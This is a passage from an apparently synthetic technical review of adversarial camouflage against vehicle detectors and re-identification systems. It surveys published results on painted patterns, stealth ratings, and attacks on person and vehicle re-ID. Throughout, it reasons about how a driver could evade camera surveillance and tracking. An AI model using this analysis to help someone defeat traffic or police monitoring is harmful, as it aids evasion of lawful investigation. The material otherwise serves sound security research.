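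Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the first tests of printed patches seen from above, in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They put patches on car roofs and on the ground around cars. Woo and Lee (2026) compared the two positions in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. In digital tests, strips around the car worked best and reduced YOLOv3's objectness score by 86%. In real aerial pictures, a roof patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres worked better, and reduced the score by 66% to 80%. Strips on the ground would also be useless to a moving car. Simulating weather while computing the patches didn't reliably help, although it had helped RAUCA.

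Shrestha and colleagues had less success with their roof decals. In simulation, the computed decal lowered each detector's performance by at most 2.6 percentage points more than a control decal of the same size did. Most of the apparent effect came from having any large object on the roof. The printed decals had no detectable effect, but the test was small and could rule out only true success rates above 13.3%. The simulated rate was 12.1%, so the printed decals may have worked as well as the simulated ones or not at all.

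Yeghiazaryan and colleagues also changed the shape of the car, again only in simulation. With ordinary paint, bulges of up to 40% of the car's width had success rates of 90% in the simpler renderer and 79% in the more realistic one, where the best paint pattern reached 70%. Bulges half that size, combined with squares in five fixed colours, did almost as well. The larger bulges could stick out by as much as 72 cm on a car 1.8 metres wide, so they are unlikely to be used on the road. But the result fits Di and colleagues' view that a car's outline helps detectors find it despite its paint, and a wrap can't change the outline.

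### From one picture to a whole pass

All these rates are for single pictures, but a video camera takes many of each passing car. If a detector misses the car in a share $m$ of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of missing it in all $n$ frames is $m^n$, as in the earlier example with 60 frames. YOLOv5 missed the wrapped Peugeot in 17% of pictures, so its chance of missing the car in all of five independent frames would be $0.17^5$, or about 0.014%, which is roughly one in 7,000 passes.

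Real frames are not independent. In the extreme case they are perfectly correlated, so the detector misses either all five or none, and the chance of a complete escape is 17%. For anything in between, a simple model gives

$$P(\text{all }n\text{ missed})=\prod_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{m\theta+k}{\theta+k},\qquad \theta=\frac1r-1$$

where $r$ is the correlation between any two frames. With $r=0.5$, the answer is about 5%.

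| Test | Missed in one picture | All five missed, independent | All five missed, perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Peugeot, YOLOv5 | 3.9% | 0.00001% | 3.9% |
| Wrapped Peugeot, YOLOv5 | 17% | 0.014% | 17% |
| Wrapped Audi, model used to compute the pattern | 50% | 3% | 50% |
| Infrared stickers, Faster R-CNN | 91% | 64% | 91% |

A detector's chance of missing a car in every frame can't be higher than its chance of missing it in any particular frame, however the frames are related. Suppose a car approaches a camera and the miss rates in five successive views are 40%, 30%, 10%, 3% and 2%. The average is 17%, but the car can go undetected in at most 2% of passes. A pattern's worst angle therefore limits its success more than its average miss rate does, and RAUCA's results with the moving cameras suggest that even a strong pattern has several bad angles. The teams that tested full-size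 cars report rates for separate pictures, not complete passes, so the correlation between frames on a real road is still unknown.

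## Patterns designed to look ordinary to people

Most of the patterns described so far are conspicuous to officers on the road, operators watching live video and investigators reviewing recordings. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which computes camouflage from a fixed palette for military use, points out that detectors are often only the first stage of a chain that alerts human operators. An operator who notices a car that the detector missed can follow it manually, and the car's unusual appearance also makes it easier to look for later. A pattern that defeats the software may therefore leave a driver worse off than plain grey paint would.

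Attackers have long known that people may notice a conspicuous pattern, but few have tested whether their own patterns look ordinary. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 papers that called their attack natural or stealthy. Eleven of the 20 included no experiment to support the claim, and only five tested it on people.

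### Three meanings of "stealth"

Researchers can mean three different things when they say a pattern looks ordinary. A car *blends in* if people have trouble finding it in the scene, like a green car in front of a hedge. A car *looks normal* if people see it and assume its paint is a factory finish. A car *looks decorated* if people notice the unusual paint and attribute it to the owner's taste.

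Matching the background suits a parked car that people see from a known direction. A moving car passes hedges, brick walls and other cars within seconds, and one coat of paint can't match them all. A driver would gain most from a car that looks ordinary, because few people remember a grey hatchback, but an ordinary finish leaves little room for an adversarial pattern.

*Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses "itasha" cars, which carry large pictures of anime characters, as an example of decoration. People stare at these cars but see the pictures as art, whereas the dizzying wraps on carmakers' prototypes are obviously meant to hide something. An itasha car may arouse no suspicion, but a witness could probably describe it the next day.

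*Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (2022) similarly criticizes earlier attacks because people can still easily see the painted object, even though the patterns resemble natural things such as dogs or a smile.

### Copying a picture or its style

The *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (DAS) aims for decoration, on the argument that people accept an attractive painting on a vehicle more readily than meaningless distortion. People recognise things largely by shape, so the method penalises changes to its seed picture most heavily along the edges:

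$$L_{\text{edge}}=\lVert(\beta E+1)\odot(T-T_0)\rVert_2^2$$

$T_0$ is the texture with the seed picture on it, and $E$ is 1 on the picture's edges and 0 elsewhere. With $\beta$ set to 8, the weight on an edge is 9. Because the weight is squared, a change on an edge is penalized 81 times as much as the same change elsewhere.

Style transfer copies the look of a picture without copying its contents. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) used it against image classifiers in a method called AdvCam, which can disguise an attack as rust on a road sign, for example. Cai, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Vehicle Adversarial Camouflage Texture Generation Based on Neural Style Transfer*, extended the idea to a whole car body. They run the texture and a chosen style picture through VGG19, an older image classifier. Each layer of VGG19 responds to many visual features, and the Gram matrix records how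 strongly each pair of features occurs together:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

$F_{ik}$ is the response of feature $i$ at position $k$. Because the sum covers all positions, the matrix may record that green tends to occur with ragged edges, but not where. The style loss compares the matrices of the texture $T$ and the style picture $S$ over several layers:

$$L_{\text{style}}=\sum_l\frac{w_l}{C_lH_lW_l}\,\lVert G(T_l)-G(S_l)\rVert_F^2$$

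Here $w_l$ is the weight of layer $l$, and $C_l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are its number of features, height and width. Cai and colleagues add this to the usual attack on YOLOv3, so a texture can look like foliage without copying any particular leaf.

One proposal is to judge stealth with standard formulas for the similarity between the camouflaged picture and the original scene. Li and colleagues compared three of these formulas with people's ratings of attacked cars. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for SSIM, 0.36 for PSNR and 0.11 for LPIPS. A good similarity score is therefore poor evidence that people would think a car looks natural.

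### Sampling the paint from an image generator

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Because it is trained on a vast number of captioned pictures, it strongly tends to produce images that people find plausible. *CNCA* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses one such model, Stable Diffusion, to create the car's pattern. This method also produced the older of the two patterns on the full-size Audi.

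The attacker writes a prompt such as "yellow black graffiti", which a text encoder turns into a list of numbers, $F_{\text{text}}$. The program adds a second list, $F_{\text{adv}}$, and the generator turns both into a texture:

$$T=\text{Gen}\big([\kappa(F_{\text{adv}}),F_{\text{text}}]\big),\qquad \kappa(F)_i=\min(\max(F_i,-\tau),\tau)$$

The program then follows the usual white-box procedure against YOLOv3, but adjusts $F_{\text{adv}}$ instead of the texture's pixels. The limit $\tau$ keeps each number in $F_{\text{adv}}$ small, so the texture stays close to the prompt. Lyu and colleagues also rearranged the UV map to keep neighbouring panels together, so the generated picture can continue across the body.

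In CARLA, the average AP50 over six detectors was 78% for a normal car, 68% for a random pattern, 50.4% for ACTIVE and 49.5% for CNCA. CNCA's generated pattern was therefore at least as strong an attack as ACTIVE, a good pattern of the older kind. Attack strength varied somewhat with the prompt. On YOLOv3, AP50 was 48% for yellow and black graffiti and 56% for zebra stripes, compared with 71% for normal paint. All six published prompts specify bold, decorative designs rather than a normal finish.

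### Starting from the colours of the street

Xie and colleagues use itasha cars, which are decorated with anime characters, only as an example of a design that people accept. Their own method, UYE, starts from the background and draws no anime characters. Its first stage searches for the texture with the smallest squared error against 300 simulated street scenes. The average of those scenes minimises squared error, so the texture should tend towards the street's average colours.

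The second stage turns this base pattern $T_{\text{base}}$ into an attack:

$$L=L_{\text{attack}}+\delta\lVert T-T_{\text{base}}\rVert_2+\lambda L_{\text{per}}+\mu L_{\text{smooth}}$$

The attack term shifts the attention of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, from the car to the background, in the hope that the pattern will work on many detectors. $L_{\text{per}}$ rewards a high naturalness score from a small network. Xie and colleagues trained that network on 5,000 pictures scored by GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, because collecting scores from people is slow and expensive.

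In simulation, UYE lowered AP50 from 56% to 22% on YOLOv8 and from 61% to 12% on Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector. The base pattern without the attack lowered Grounding DINO's AP50 to 34%, so more than half of the drop on that detector came from matching the street's colours.

### Editing photographs of cars

Fang and colleagues edit photographs in two ways. Image-level edits copy the pixels just around the vehicle, so they acknowledge that a moving vehicle would need continual repainting. Scene-level edits avoid this by copying something common in that type of scene, such as trees beside a road.

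In the first of two training stages, an image generator learns to restyle the vehicle while keeping its pattern of light and dark, which preserves the apparent shape. The second stage adds a loss that pushes the detector towards classifying the vehicle as background, and a penalty for departing from the first stage's colours.

Fang and colleagues summarise the result as a drop in AP50 of more than 38%, which matches their smallest lead, in percentage points, over two rival styling methods, AdvCam and Diff-PGD. Compared with unedited photographs, AP50 fell much further, by 69 to 87 points. Most of that drop came from the attack. Restyling alone lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 on everyday photographs only from 86% to about 66%.

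These figures describe edited pictures, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model 3D shape, materials or changes of viewpoint. Brightness in a photograph depends on shadow and reflection as well as the paint's colour, so the method can't determine which paint would produce the edited picture. It also doesn't ensure that edits to the front and side views of a car match, although both views may show the same wing.

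Two further tests leave this problem open. Fang and colleagues pasted scene-level cars into new backgrounds with different weather and seasons, where AP50 was 38%, compared with 99.5% for unedited cars. This suggests that one finish can work in several places, but each car kept its original angle to the camera. The projector test on small models also covered only one viewing direction, because the camera stood close to the projector. All 15 pictures counted as successes, but the confidence thresholds were very high, at 0.948 for aerial scenes and 0.806 for ground-level ones. Some camouflaged vehicles scored up to about 0.7, and Lin and colleagues' roadside system would have recorded them because its threshold was 0.35.

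### What the user studies measured

| Study | People | Question | Plain car | Study's own pattern | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Camouflage* | 130 | Is the picture "natural and realistic"? | Not included | 81% yes | 19% and 77% yes |
| Li and colleagues | 126 | How natural is it, from 1 to 5? | 3.93 | None | 2.77 at best |
| Lyu and colleagues | 45 | How natural is the vehicle, from 1 to 5? | 4.68 | 2.84 | 1.84 to 2.11 |
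| Xie and colleagues | 20 | How natural is it, from 0 to 10? | No score given | 6.0 | 2.4 to 6.1 |
| Fang and colleagues | Not stated in the text | Which edit best matches the reference area? | Not an option | 53% (image-level), 85% (scene-level) | 3% to 37% |

In both studies that published a score for a plain car, the plain car scored far higher than the best pattern. CNCA scored clearly higher than the patterns it was compared with, but still below the middle of the scale. AdvCam did well in its own test, which contained no unaltered pictures. Li and colleagues also applied AdvCam and four other attacks to simulated cars, and none of the five scored above 2.77.

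The study by Xie and colleagues is harder to interpret. One rival pattern, LAP, scored 5.4 in their first round of ratings and 3.7 in a later one with the same set-up. GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.93, but this was calculated from only seven averages, one for each pattern. GPT-4o also rated the UYE car as more natural than the plain car, 5.9 to 5.2, which makes little sense if the score measures how normal a car looks.

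Fang and colleagues asked people about the match in style, so their result is about blending in. In a second study, they asked which of three edited vehicles looked most natural in the scene. People chose the one made with the full method 71% of the time in aerial pictures and 95% of the time in everyday ones, but the other two were made with weakened versions of the same method.

These ratings don't directly measure whether people would notice the car on a road. Participants know they are judging a picture, look straight at the car, and usually see one odd paint job after another. A passing officer has other things to do and sees the car among hundreds of plain ones. The officer might overlook a pattern that scored 2 on a screen, or notice one that scored 4 when it was shown alongside garish patterns. A low rating is fair evidence that people would find the car strange once they looked at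 it, but a high rating is only weak evidence that they wouldn't notice it.

The choice of pictures also affects the ratings. Li and colleagues found that angle, distance and light could change them by up to 35%, and that cars looked more natural from further away. UPC, the flat-patch method, scored higher than AdvCam overall but lower at some angles and at 10 metres. An attacker could therefore make a pattern seem more natural by choosing favourable views.

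Li and colleagues came closest to measuring whether people notice these patterns, by tracking participants' eyes for the 2.5 seconds each picture was on screen. People rated attacks as less natural when their gaze settled more on the vehicle. A better test would show people ordinary traffic footage, give them an unrelated reason to watch it, and then ask which cars they remembered. Another would time how long people take to find the car, a measure Xie and colleagues mention from earlier camouflage research. None of the five studies ran either test.

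### Whether looking natural weakens the attack

In theory, a naturalness rule can only hurt. If $N$ is the set of natural-looking textures and $A$ is the set of all textures, then

$$\min_{T\in N}L(T)\ \ge\ \min_{T\in A}L(T)$$

because every texture in $N$ is also in $A$. But this compares the best possible textures on the surrogate. A program rarely finds the best one, and a rule that keeps it away from odd textures may help its search. The rule may also reduce overfitting to the surrogate and so help on other detectors.

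Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, tested directly how much a naturalness constraint weakens an attack. They used their method, PAV-Camou, to compute one pattern without the constraint and one with it, borrowing the constraint from work on clothing. The table compares their results with those for CNCA and UYE. All figures are percentages, and lower ones mean a stronger attack. They are precision for PAV-Camou in simulation, the share of video frames with a detection for its printed model, and AP50 for the rest.

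| Test | Detector | Plain car | Less natural pattern | More natural pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAV-Camou, simulation | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | 87.4 | 9.1 | 36.8 |
| PAV-Camou, simulation | YOLOv3 | 83.9 | 28.0 | 23.5 |
| PAV-Camou, 1:20 model | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | 81.8 | 9.1 | 64.8 |
| PAV-Camou, 1:20 model | YOLOv3 | 62.5 | 1.1 | 28.4 |
| CNCA, no limit or $\tau=0.5$ | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 71.2 | 52.0 | 44.9 |
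| CNCA, $\tau=0.5$ or $\tau=0.1$ | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 71.2 | 44.9 | 60.6 |
| UYE, without or with naturalness terms | YOLOv8 | 55.6 | 12.4 | 21.8 |

In simulation, the naturalness constraint made PAV-Camou much less effective against its surrogate but no less effective against YOLOv3, which fits the idea that the constraint reduces overfitting. On the printed model, the constraint made the camouflage much less effective against both detectors, and SSD detected the natural version in 84% of frames, the same rate as for the plain car. Liu and colleagues report no human ratings, so the gain in naturalness is unmeasured.

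For CNCA, tightening the limit to 0.5 improved both the attack and people's opinion of the texture. Tightening it further to 0.1 produced the texture people liked best but weakened the attack by 16 points. The scores are average ranks among five textures, so that texture's score of 4.79 means that nearly everyone ranked it first, not that it looked like normal paint.

UYE's naturalness terms weakened the attack overall. However, when the program was already keeping the pattern close to the street's colours, adding the naturalness score improved both results, lowering YOLOv8's AP50 from 32% to 22% and raising GPT-4o's rating from 4.6 to 5.9.

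The gain did not carry over to a real object. Xie and colleagues printed the patterns on paper, stuck them to a toy truck and photographed it on asphalt. YOLOv8 scored 74% on the bare truck and 84% with the UYE pattern, so the pattern made the truck easier to detect. The same pattern lowered Grounding DINO's score only from 92% to 80%. The DAS pattern was the most effective on both detectors, lowering the score to 72% on YOLOv8 and 62% on Grounding DINO, but GPT-4o rated it the least natural.

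## Attacks on re-identification

When a detector finds a patterned car, as all six usually did with the wrapped Peugeot, the image goes to the re-ID model. The pattern then has to defeat that model more often than a plain wrap would. There is far less evidence on attacks against re-ID than on attacks against detectors. Only one published attack appears to target vehicle re-ID, and it alters image files rather than the car's paint. The rest of the evidence comes from the related tasks of recognising a car's make and model and re-identifying people.

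### Changing distances instead of scores

A re-ID search ranks the gallery by how far each stored embedding lies from the query's. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the squared distance between a query $q$ and a gallery picture $x$ is

$$d(q,x)=\lVert F(q)-F(x)\rVert^2=2-2\,\text{sim}(q,x)$$

where $F$ is the model and sim is the cosine similarity. Two pictures with a similarity of 0.96 are 0.08 apart, and two with a similarity of 0.48 are 1.04 apart.

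*Vehicle Re-identification Method Based on Vehicle Attribute* (2021) lists several loss functions for training re-ID models, including the triplet loss. It compares a picture $a$ with another picture $p$ of the same vehicle and a picture $n$ of a different one:

$$L_{\text{triplet}}=\max\big(0,\ d(a,p)-d(a,n)+m\big)$$

The loss reaches zero once the other vehicle is further away than the true match by at least the margin $m$. An attacker tries to reverse this, either by pushing the query away from its true matches, so that they fall in the ranking, or by pulling it towards another vehicle, whose pictures then rise to the top.

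Attacks on classifiers don't reliably do either, according to Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*. Many re-ID models learn by sorting training pictures into identities, but the software ignores those classes in use and compares only distances. An attack can push two pictures of one person across a class boundary and leave them as close to each other as before, so a search still matches them. Bai and colleagues therefore attack the distance itself:

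$$x_{\text{adv}}=x\pm\epsilon\cdot\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial d(q,x)}{\partial x}\right)$$

The plus sign makes the picture less similar to the query, the minus sign makes it more similar, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to any pixel. In one example with pictures of people, noise too faint to see cut a true match's similarity from 0.829 to 0.105 and raised a different person's from 0.120 to 0.803. In principle, an attacker could backpropagate the same gradient through a differentiable renderer to a car's texture, as attacks on detectors do.

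The attacker still needs a reference point to move the picture's features away from or towards. *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks* (Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch, 2020) calls reference pictures "guides". Its Self Metric Attack needs only the picture under attack, while its Furthest-Negative Attack uses a set of guides.

Success also depends on pictures that the attacker has never seen. A detector compares one picture's score with a fixed threshold, so the attacker knows what score to aim for, but the result of a re-ID search depends on the rest of the gallery. Suppose a pattern lowers the hatchback's similarity to its true match from 0.96 to 0.70. The true match drops to second place if one other car scores 0.80, but if no other car scores above 0.60, it stays first and the attack fails. The same pattern could therefore work when the search covers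 a whole city's cars and fail when it covers only the six that left a roundabout in the last minute.

### The one attack on vehicle re-ID

*Adversarial Attacks on Vehicle Re-Identification* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2021) proposed the Average Furthest-Negative Attack (AFNA). In re-ID, a negative is a picture of a different vehicle. AFNA moves a picture towards the negatives that look least like the vehicle it shows. The team reported that AFNA got better results than several other metric attacks on a re-ID network called baselineNet, and took less computing time.

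They used VeRi-776, the standard set of traffic-camera pictures. *Cross Domain Knowledge Learning with Dual-branch Adversarial Network for Vehicle Re-identification* (2019) describes its test set as 11,579 pictures of 200 vehicles, with 1,678 of the pictures serving as queries. The pictures are realistic, but a driver couldn't carry out the attack. It makes barely visible changes to an existing picture, so the attacker would need access to the operator's files or network. Such faint changes would also be unlikely to survive printing, daylight and a camera's image compression.

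AFNA is therefore evidence that vehicle re-ID models have the same weakness as other neural networks, but it does not estimate what paint could do. No attack on vehicle re-ID seems to have followed. Researchers have continued to develop attacks on person re-ID, including some that aim to work on unfamiliar models, such as *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (2024) and *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (2025).

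### Stickers against make and model recognition

Software can also recognise a car's make and model from its picture. Siddiqui and Boukerche attacked such software with computed patches that resemble stickers in *Adversarial Patches-based Attacks on Automated Vehicle Make and Model Recognition Systems* (2020). The patches lowered recall by up to 37%. Recall here is the share of cars of each make and model that the software labels correctly, averaged over all makes and models.

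Siddiqui (2021), in *Securing Connected and Automated Surveillance Systems against Network Intrusions and Adversarial Attacks*, gives the full results and a stronger patch. The target was ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained to distinguish 281 vehicle makes and models in front views from roadside cameras. Siddiqui started from a plain grey square and changed its pixels to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label, with penalties for rough patterns and unprintable colours. Siddiqui made the stronger patch by giving the confidence term ten times its earlier weight. Each patch measured 50 by 50 pixels before scaling, about 5% of the 224 by 224 picture.

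| Patch and position | Average recall |
|---|---|
| No patch | 0.979 |
| Random noise, random position | 0.933 |
| First patch, random position | 0.617 |
| Stronger patch, random position | 0.505 |
| Stronger patch, over the car's front | 0.487 |
| Stronger patch, top left corner of the picture | 0.932 |

A random-noise patch that hid as much of the car lowered performance by only about five percentage points, so nearly all of the adversarial patch's effect came from its computed pattern rather than from hiding a badge or part of the grille. The adversarial patch had almost no effect in the top left corner of the image, where it probably covered little or none of the car.

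Siddiqui pasted the patches into image files and reported no test with a printed sticker. The attack also relied on full knowledge of the target model, since Siddiqui computed and tested the patches on the same ResNet-50. A real sticker would have to remain effective despite all the losses that weakened the pattern on the Peugeot.

A wrong make or model, like a wrong vehicle class, would hide the car only from searches that filter by that attribute. If the sticker produced the same wrong label at every camera, the label would even help link the car's sightings. Siddiqui did not measure how consistent the wrong labels were.

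### Evidence from people

Researchers have gone further with pictures of people, and no equivalent tests on cars seem to exist. *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking* (2020) reports that an attack, again made by changing image files, cut one leading system's accuracy from 91.8% to 1.4%.

Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, used visible patches, which are closer to what a person could wear than faint noise is. They trained a network to produce patches against one re-ID model, OSNet, then tested them on a second, ResNet-50. Some patches had no restrictions on their appearance. For others, they used a diffusion model to keep the patches looking natural.

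| Patch on a picture of a person | mAP, model used in training | mAP, unfamiliar model | Rank-1, unfamiliar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% | 97% |
| Random | 75% | 68% | 96% |
| Unrestricted | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Natural-looking | 5% | 43% | 87% |

The unrestricted patch transferred almost perfectly to the other model, but both models were trained on the same images, which makes transfer easier. The natural-looking patch worked well only on the model used to train it. On the other model, the top search result was still correct for 87% of queries. Looking natural weakened this patch more than it weakened most of the car patterns tested in simulation.

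The experiment has limited implications for paint because Claudel and colleagues pasted the patches into image files and left physical tests to future work. Their network also designs each patch for a specific picture, so two pictures of one person can carry different patches, whereas a car has the same paint in every picture.

In the closest physical test, *advPattern*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) printed patterns, attached them to clothes and photographed the wearers. They assumed that the wearer could not alter any stored picture, change clothes between cameras or know which picture an investigator would search for. But they also assumed that the wearer had full knowledge of the re-ID model and photographs of themselves taken from each camera's position.

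Their method relies on the fact that cameras differ in angle, lighting and colour. The same shirt therefore looks slightly different to each one, and advPattern looks for a pattern that makes the model exaggerate those differences. In its simplest form, it minimises the similarity between every pair of pictures from different cameras:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}\text{sim}\big(x_i(\delta),x_j(\delta)\big)$$

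Here $\delta$ is the pattern and $x_i(\delta)$ is the wearer's picture from camera $i$ with the pattern on it. The full version also rewards high similarity between pictures from the *same* camera. This should give each camera its own cluster of embeddings, as if each had filmed a different person. As in many attacks on detectors, the program also varies the pictures at random and avoids colours that print badly.

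Five people wore the printed patterns at 14 positions, about 5 to 10 metres from the cameras. The model's rank-1 accuracy averaged 27.1%, which the paper compares with 87.9% without a pattern, a figure from a separate test on ordinary pictures of 30 people. The table of results by position implies that the model matched the wearers every time when they had no pattern on, so the real drop was probably larger than the reported one. With the patterns on, rank-1 accuracy was zero at four positions but 80% at another, almost nine metres from the camera. Wang and colleagues attribute the attack's weaker results to distance and angle.

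The pattern was much weaker when printed. Patterns added digitally lowered the average similarity between pictures of the wearer to 0.479 and rank-1 accuracy to 4.2%. Printed patterns lowered the similarity by only 0.144, to 0.692. That was still enough to spoil most searches, because the gallery held pictures of hundreds of other people, and some of them now scored higher than the wearer's own. A tracker that compares only a few candidates might still have matched the wearer. The published results include no random printed pattern, so the share of the effect due to optimisation is unknown.

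This attack is also more likely to work with clothes than with a car. A shirt is much of what distinguishes one person from another in a distant picture, so an attacker who controls the shirt controls much of the embedding. A wrap covers more of a car than a shirt does of a person, but it doesn't change the car's shape, wheels or lights. The wearers also had to defeat only three cameras, all of which the attacker had studied, whereas a driver would need pictures from every camera on the route.

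### Pictures from before and after the wrap

A bold, fixed pattern makes a wrapped car harder to match to pictures taken before the wrap, but it makes pictures taken afterward easier to match to each other because they all show the same rare pattern.

In this invented example, an embedding has only three numbers, which represent a car's shape, its ordinary paint colour and any bold pattern. (Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and few have such a clear meaning.) The hatchback passes cameras A and B while it is plain grey and again after its owner has wrapped it. A stranger's grey saloon passes too.

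| Picture | Shape | Colour | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hatchback, camera A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Plain hatchback, camera B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Wrapped hatchback, camera A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Wrapped hatchback, camera B | 0.28 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Stranger's saloon | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0 |

Each row has length 1, so the similarity of two pictures is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For the two wrapped pictures, it is $0.60\times0.28+0.80\times0.96\approx0.94$.

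| Pair of pictures | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Plain at A, plain at B | 0.96 |
| Plain at A, stranger's saloon | 0.80 |
| Plain at A, wrapped at A | 0.48 |
| Plain at A, wrapped at B | 0.22 |
| Wrapped at A, wrapped at B | 0.94 |
| Wrapped at A, stranger's saloon | 0.17 |

The wrap prevents Lin and colleagues' tracker from matching pictures of the hatchback taken before and after it was applied. The tracker rejects any pair with a similarity below 0.52, and these pairs score at most 0.48. If an investigator searches with last year's photograph, the stranger's saloon will appear before any picture of the wrapped hatchback.

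Matches among the new pictures become more reliable, even though their similarity is slightly lower than before. When the hatchback was plain, its true match scored 0.16 higher than the saloon. With the wrap, the lead is 0.77, so the model could make much larger errors and still choose the right car. The wrap removes the protection a plain car gets from the many near-identical cars on the road. Those lookalikes are why Liu and colleagues concluded that an exact match needs the plate.

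The wrap therefore helps the driver against a search that starts from a photograph taken before the car was wrapped, but not against a tracker that follows cars from one camera to the next. The tracker compares pictures taken minutes apart, all of which show the wrap. Even against the search, the wrap can stop helping after a single plate read, because once one new picture is linked to the owner's plate number, a search by appearance can find the rest.

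The example assumes that the model responds consistently to the pattern, and a real model might not. The models that Ben Mabrouk and colleagues tested did much worse on vehicle types missing from their training data, and few training sets are likely to contain many cars in adversarial paint. A model might give such a car erratic embeddings, or place all boldly patterned cars close together. The pattern must also be rare to make a car more distinctive. If hundreds of local cars had the same wrap, each would again have near-doubles. The argument therefore needs testing on real models, which nobody seems to have done.

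Most published studies test attacks only on matching a car's altered images to its unaltered ones, a match that a wrap easily prevents. Altering only the query or only the gallery images resembles searching for a newly wrapped car among old photographs.

| Study | Subject | What the attack altered | Pictures that carried the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | People | Image files | Gallery only |
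| Claudel and colleagues | People | Image files | Query only, it appears |
| Yu and colleagues | Vehicles | Image files | Attacked pictures, but not the reference pictures |
| Wang and colleagues | People | Printed patterns on clothes | Query and the wearer's gallery pictures |

Only advPattern addresses matching between pictures that both show the pattern. A wrapped car would show its pattern in every picture, so a mean average precision of 0.4% after an attack on the query alone is little evidence of whether a camera network could follow the car across a city.

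### What a pattern would have to do

Let $b_j$ be the old pictures of the car and $w_i$ the new ones, and let $t$ be the similarity below which the system rejects a match. To break every link, a pattern must satisfy

$$\text{sim}(w_i,b_j)<t\ \text{ for all } i,j,\qquad \text{sim}(w_i,w_k)<t\ \text{ for all } i\ne k$$

Almost any large change of appearance helps with the first condition. The second requires the same paint to produce a different embedding at every camera. Embeddings of 2,048 numbers have enough room for this, since up to 2,048 of them can all have a similarity of exactly zero to one another. But two cameras at similar heights and angles take nearly the same picture of the paint, so the pattern would have to turn small differences in angle and light into large differences between embeddings. Wang and colleagues partly achieved this for three known cameras.

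Avoiding a match is harder still when the car passes the same camera twice, because pictures from two similar mornings will be almost identical and there is hardly any difference for the pattern to exaggerate. The full advPattern method even makes the embeddings of pictures from one camera more similar. A commuter who passes the same camera every day would leave a series of sightings that are easy to link, and one plate read would identify them all. Lin and colleagues' system poses another problem because it averages the embeddings from up to 25 frames of each pass. Those frames show the car from a range of angles, so the averages from two cameras should differ less than single frames do.

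The number of links also grows faster than the number of cameras. Three cameras give three pairs of pictures, and six give 15. If a pattern broke each link 73% of the time, independently, it would break all three links in 39% of cases but all 15 in under 1%. A driver may not need to break every link, since a route with gaps is less useful to an investigator. But a few surviving links can join many sightings, because a picture that matches two others also connects those two.

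A car's owner could put different designs on the front and rear, an option that a shirt offers only in part. Cameras facing the front of the car see almost none of the panels visible from the rear. Re-ID models match front and rear views mainly by colour and general shape, so different designs might break many of those links without any computation. Links between front views would remain, as would links between rear views.

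Pulling the car towards a stranger's doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose the pattern works so well that every new picture has a similarity of at least $s$ to one picture of the stranger's car. Each new embedding then lies within an angle of $\arccos s$ of the stranger's, so any two new embeddings lie within twice that angle of each other. For $s$ of about 0.71 or more, this gives

$$\text{sim}(w_i,w_k)\ \ge\ 2s^2-1$$

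With $s=0.9$, the new pictures have a similarity of at least 0.62 to one another, which is enough for Lin and colleagues' tracker to link them. A better impersonation links the car's own sightings more strongly. The network might assign them all to the stranger, but they would still form one route, and any plate read along it would reveal the mistake. To prevent this linking, the pattern would have to make the car resemble a different stranger at each camera.

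### The missing test on a real car

There seems to be no physical test of adversarial camouflage against vehicle re-ID, either on a full-size vehicle or on a scale model. The wrapped Peugeot and Audi could have been used for one, but the researchers measured only detection.

A useful test would photograph the same car in its normal paint, in the computed pattern and, as a control, in an unoptimised bold pattern. On different days, the car would drive past several cameras, some facing its front and some its rear. The gallery would need many other vehicles, including cars of the same model and colour and a few with bold wraps.

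The researchers would then report the results separately for these comparisons:

- old pictures with new ones
- new pictures from different cameras with similar views
- new front views with new rear views
- new pictures from repeated passes of one camera

For each, they would report rank-1, mAP, and the share of complete passes that a tracker with a fixed cut-off linked correctly. Rank-1 alone could mislead in either direction, as the small drop in similarity in the advPattern test shows. At least one of the re-ID models tested should not have been used to compute the pattern, and the test should cover several cars, since results from one may depend on its shape.

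Some of the passes should take place at night. Many plate cameras then use infrared light, in which inks of different colours can look alike, so a pattern that is bold by day may partly disappear. Night pictures of the wrapped car might then resemble night pictures from before the wrap, allowing the system to match them despite the pattern. *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification* (2024) presents what Su, Li and Gong describe as the first physical attack on models that match infrared pictures with ordinary ones, but its subjects, too, were people.

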